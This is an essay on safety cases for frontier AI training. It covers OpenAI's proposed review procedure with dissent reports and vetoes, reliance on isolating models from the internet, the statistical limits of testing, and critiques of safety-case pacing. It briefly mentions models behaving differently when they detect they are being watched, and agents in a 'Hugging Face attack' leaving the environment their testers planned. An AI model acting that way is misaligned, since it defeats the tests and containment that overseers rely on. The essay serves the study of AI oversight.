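Other industries already use safety cases to present positive evidence of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It suggested that a safety case should ideally give an argument, which others can check, that limits the probability of catastrophe.

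On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but it calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the documents can soon be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

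OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train a system to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the later use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

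A dissenting report and a veto are useful because they give people inside the company a reason to look for faults. But the reviewers still work for the company, and a good procedure can't supply evidence that nobody has. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases but "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During research it therefore depends heavily on keeping models away from the live internet. A safety case based on that isolation may show that a system can't get out, but it doesn't show that the system can be trusted outside.

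Testing alone would take a great deal of work. If a system makes n independent decisions without an error, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. They would therefore need about 300,000 error-free decisions to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, and about three billion to show that it is below one in a billion. Even then, the result covers only decisions like those in the tests, and only if the system doesn't behave differently when it detects that it is being watched.

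Safety engineers usually handle the first of these limits by drawing a boundary around a system, describing the conditions in which people will use it and arguing that it is safe in those conditions (Long, 2026, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*). Long thinks applying this method to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. The Hugging Face attack shows one difficulty, because the agents left the environment their testers had planned for them.

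More convincing evidence would combine several kinds of test. Outside auditors could plant hidden faults in some models and see whether the developer's methods find them. Developers could predict how the next, more capable model will behave in situations its training left out, and publish the predictions before testing it. Researchers could also examine a model's internals for the reasons it behaves well, so that a safety case would not rest on behaviour alone. Success in all these tests would support the claim about present training methods far better than any comparison with evolution, though only for systems not much more capable than those tested.

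Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases will work soon, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also compares waiting for a failed safety case to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge.

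His criticism is a good reason not to make safety cases the only safeguard, but a weaker reason to do without them, because a company that can't write a convincing case has at least found out what it doesn't know. The company may still not act on this in time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has already outpaced several practices for managing the risks, and that some risks now appear during development.
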